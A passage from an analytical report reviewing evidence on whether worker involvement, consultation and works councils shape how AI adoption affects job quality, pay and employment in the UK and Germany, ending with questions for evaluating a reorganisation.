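Many organisations reported both gains and losses, so the researchers also asked about the net effect. Organisations with more high-involvement management reported better net effects, but the differences were small. With each extra point of involvement, organisations rated the net effect on kinds of job 0.27 points higher on a five-point scale, and the effect on job quality 0.23 points higher on a similar scale. Most organisations scored within about half a point of the average for involvement, so the typical difference in job quality linked to involvement was closer to a tenth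 of a point. The full model, which also included industry and region, explained 10% of the variation in job quality.

Hayton and colleagues also conclude that AI is more likely to harm job quality in poorly prepared regions. They scored each region's "innovation readiness" from its education, training, broadband and mobile coverage. In a region one standard deviation above average, their estimates imply that executives who viewed the technology one point more favourably rated its effect on job quality about 0.12 points higher. In a region one standard deviation below average, they rated it about 0.15 points lower. But this result concerns executives' opinions of the technology, and the researchers asked only adopters about job quality, so they could not compare organisations with and without it.

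The survey is weak evidence that giving workers a say is decisive. In each organisation, the same executive described its management, judged the technology and predicted its effect on the "typical employee". The definition of job quality that interviewers read out included having a say at work, so organisations that consult their staff should score higher on job quality almost by definition. The involvement score also combines consultation with training and trust, so it can't show whether consultation itself helped. Hayton and colleagues warn that they surveyed each organisation only once, so any causal reading is speculative. A prosperous, well-run employer may both consult its staff and offer better jobs.

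The data are also old. The Institute for the Future of Work says they cover adoption up to 2023, but the researchers finished collecting them within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

### What workers and other studies add

*Firm-level adoption of AI and automation technologies* (Liu and Hayton, 2024) describes 11 British cases, although the Pissarides Review's *Workstream 2* page gives the number of organisations as 12. At one hospital, dictation software made work harder for some doctors because it didn't suit the way they worked. Liu and Hayton think it matters a great deal whether doctors and secretaries can decide which tasks to use it for. They found that employees who helped program welding robots felt more secure and more in control. Where staff were worried about robots, some employers offered them 20% of the returns.

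Giving workers a say did not solve every problem. Some welders lost satisfaction because they no longer made the product themselves. Sometimes the new technology most affected colleagues of the person using it, much like the engineers in California who had to correct code that other departments had written with AI. An employer that consults only a tool's future users will not hear from these colleagues.

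None of the employers reported layoffs caused by the technology. But only about 12% of the nearly 100 businesses the researchers approached became case studies, and Liu and Hayton acknowledge that companies that had dismissed people may have been less willing to talk.

Two newer papers, which IFOW presented in February 2026 as support for its view, report more mixed results. In *To help or hinder?*, Zhou, Leiva-Granados and colleagues used answers from 4,853 UK employees. Employers with employee-centred personnel policies got more of the benefits of established technology such as laptops, including flexibility and learning. But even at these employers, newer technologies, including AI and robotics, were often associated with lower job security. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that good management decides the outcome. Staff who are consulted about a tool can still worry that a later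 version will replace them.

In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Employee Pay in the United Kingdom*, Schulz, Valizade and colleagues (2025) examined employees' say over pay, not over technology. They combined a survey of 2,001 employers with one of 5,460 employees. Because they didn't know who worked where, they matched each employee to the average for employers of similar size in the same industry and region. People who used AI more often earned more, but among those with few or no qualifications, only frequent users did. Where employees had more say over pay, the lowest-qualified AI users earned substantially more, which made pay more equal. Across all employees, however, heavy AI use combined with more say over pay was associated with lower pay.

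IFOW writes in its summary that lower-paid workers gain "only when" AI is widely used and workers are involved in decisions. Schulz and colleagues make the weaker claim that involvement appears to explain part of the gain. They also note that British employers who invested in advanced AI typically did so without informing or consulting their staff, so there are few cases to study in which workers had a real say.

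### Support, recognition and a part in the planning

In *AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here's How to Support Them*, Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg describe how the medical centre and the law firm supported the staff who built AI tools. Both gave staff a secure place to test AI and trained them to use it. The medical centre's teams worked on discharge summaries that patients could understand, and the law firm's teams worked on legal research.

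Besides counting this work towards promotion, the medical centre kept running workshops and assigned technical specialists to its most important projects. Its teams used shared standards to judge whether a tool worked, and they got help screening tools for risks and connecting them to existing systems. The law firm did little beyond the initial training. It ended up with three tools in use, compared with 141 at the medical centre. According to MIT Sloan, the law firm's experts who dropped out quietly stopped doing the everyday testing rather than refusing to take part.

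Two cases are enough to show how a project can fail and to refute the idea that access to AI and some training will always produce useful tools. The medical centre introduced its practices together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The researchers found no meaningful differences in the two organisations' readiness for AI, access to technology or regulation, but the organisations differed in other ways. Doctors at an academic medical centre can publish what they learn, while lawyers who bill by the hour lose chargeable time. A bigger organisation also has room for more tools.

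The number of tools in use also doesn't show whether the staff who built them were better off. The medical centre's main advantage was that it supported and rewarded building tools, which is different from letting staff decide what to build or how to divide their jobs.

A factory experiment in the 1940s came closer to testing whether a say in job redesign makes a difference. Lester Coch and John French studied an American pyjama factory that was changing its working methods and piece rates. Managers only explained the change to one group. Another group chose representatives to help plan it, and in two smaller groups everybody took part. Output in the first group stayed well below its old level, and 17% of its members quit within 40 days. Nobody quit in the other groups, and where everybody had taken part, output rose to about 14% above its old level. But each group had fewer than 20 people,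 and when French and two colleagues ran a similar experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory, participation made no difference to output.

There is no comparable experiment with AI. IFOW's *Good Work Design and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a project with eight British organisations. IFOW's early conclusion is that work design is "the missing link" in adopting AI well. The project was action research, in which researchers work with an organisation on the changes they study. This helps them find out what goes wrong, but makes it hard to tell what would have happened without their help.

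### What works councils change

German employees can have a much stronger say. In any workplace with five or more employees, they have the right to elect a works council, an in-house body of employee representatives that is separate from the unions (Brenscheidt, *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, 2026). The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for employers, describes the council's power over AI that can monitor staff as "a veto". That power has limits, and in 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they did there.

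The best evidence that giving workers a say can change the result comes from research on industrial robots. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025) combines German employment records with data on which plants adopted robots. When a plant automated, its existing workers were less likely to lose or leave their jobs if it had a works council. According to the study, firms also value existing workers more when replacements are scarce, so a council probably matters most to workers the firm could easily replace.

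This protection may not extend to people the firm hasn't hired yet. In America, established employers seem to have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, and no works council represents applicants. If a council saves the data scientist's job and the firm stops hiring juniors instead, the council has shifted the harm from employees to applicants and may not have reduced it.

There is more recent evidence on AI from Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, who surveyed managers at 440 German companies in 2025, and works council members at 233 of them. Managers who saw productivity gains from AI reported using them in several ways:

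| Use of the productivity gains | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Better products and fewer errors | 82% |
| Less overtime | 70% |
| More challenging jobs | 68% |
| Lower work intensity | 47% |
| Fewer staff | 40% |

More companies reduced overtime than cut staff, which is encouraging. But this doesn't show that works councils were responsible, because every company in the survey had one. The answers also came from managers. Works council members were less likely than managers to see productivity gains, and more likely to expect heavier work and less freedom to make decisions.

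Managers and councils mostly agreed that AI would not change the scope of people's duties much, so these councils have so far mainly negotiated over how companies use AI within existing jobs. The number of companies with an agreement specifically about AI rose from four in the 2024 survey to 31 in 2025, but that is still only 7% of the sample.

### The employer's case for moving faster

Giving workers a say can also slow or stop change. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that managements that don't regularly involve their works councils typically face conflict over how long AI trials last, whether to bring in outside experts, and how the company handles data and monitors performance. Elsewhere, unions have blocked some technology outright. The contract that dockworkers on America's East and Gulf coasts ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated terminals until 2030. The ban protects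 jobs that would otherwise be at risk, but it may make ports slower or more expensive for shippers and their customers.

Employers can reasonably argue that AI tools change so quickly that a company could spend months negotiating over one it will soon replace. Suppose a tool can save each of 100 employees an hour a week. If the firm introduces it immediately, half of them use it, saving 50 hours a week. If the firm first spends six months and 400 hours of staff time reaching an agreement, three quarters use it, saving 75 hours a week from then on. The slower approach catches up only 94 weeks after the start, so if the firm replaces the tool after a year, it would have saved more time by introducing the tool immediately.

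The CHRO Association advises employers to negotiate over categories of use rather than named products, so that one agreement can cover several tools and still apply when the software changes. It also recommends involving works councils early, because councils that help introduce AI report higher acceptance and smoother workflows. But it warns that a bad agreement can bind a company to terms that are hard to meet.

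A broad agreement can also disadvantage workers. If the data scientist's council approves "AI for drafting reports" this year, it may have agreed to much more than it expected once AI can also frame the questions and present the findings. A fixed review date would address this but require another negotiation. The TUC wants unions to have stronger bargaining rights over technology and workers to get a fairer share of the gains. An employer that objects to a veto over every new tool can still agree to negotiate how the savings are shared.

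### What to ask about a reorganisation

An evaluator should first get the employer's plan from before the consultation and compare it with what the firm eventually did. If nothing changed, the staff may have liked the plan, or the employer may only have informed them. Interviews with people who objected could help to tell these apart. The evaluator can then ask about the results:

- Who chose the tasks that went to AI, and could the people doing them say no? The answer should cover colleagues who check or correct the output as well as the tool's users.
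- What did the firm remove from each job, and what did it add? A list of new responsibilities is not enough. If the data scientist has taken over the analyst's tasks, the firm should be able to name the tasks she has stopped doing, or show that AI has cut the time they take. Records of hours and unfinished work would show whether that is true.
- Did pay follow? The evaluator should compare the same people's pay before and after, not the average for the job. If their work now requires more skill or responsibility, the firm should have reviewed their grades.
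- Where did the displaced people go? Someone has to follow everyone who worked there before the change, including those who resigned, and count the junior posts that the firm stopped filling. A new job elsewhere is not guaranteed. In one of IFOW's surveys, 26.5% of more than 4,000 UK employees had difficulty finding interesting jobs nearby.

The count should also include contractors. One of the employers that reported no layoffs to Liu and Hayton used to pay an outside copywriter. Its own staff now do that work with ChatGPT.
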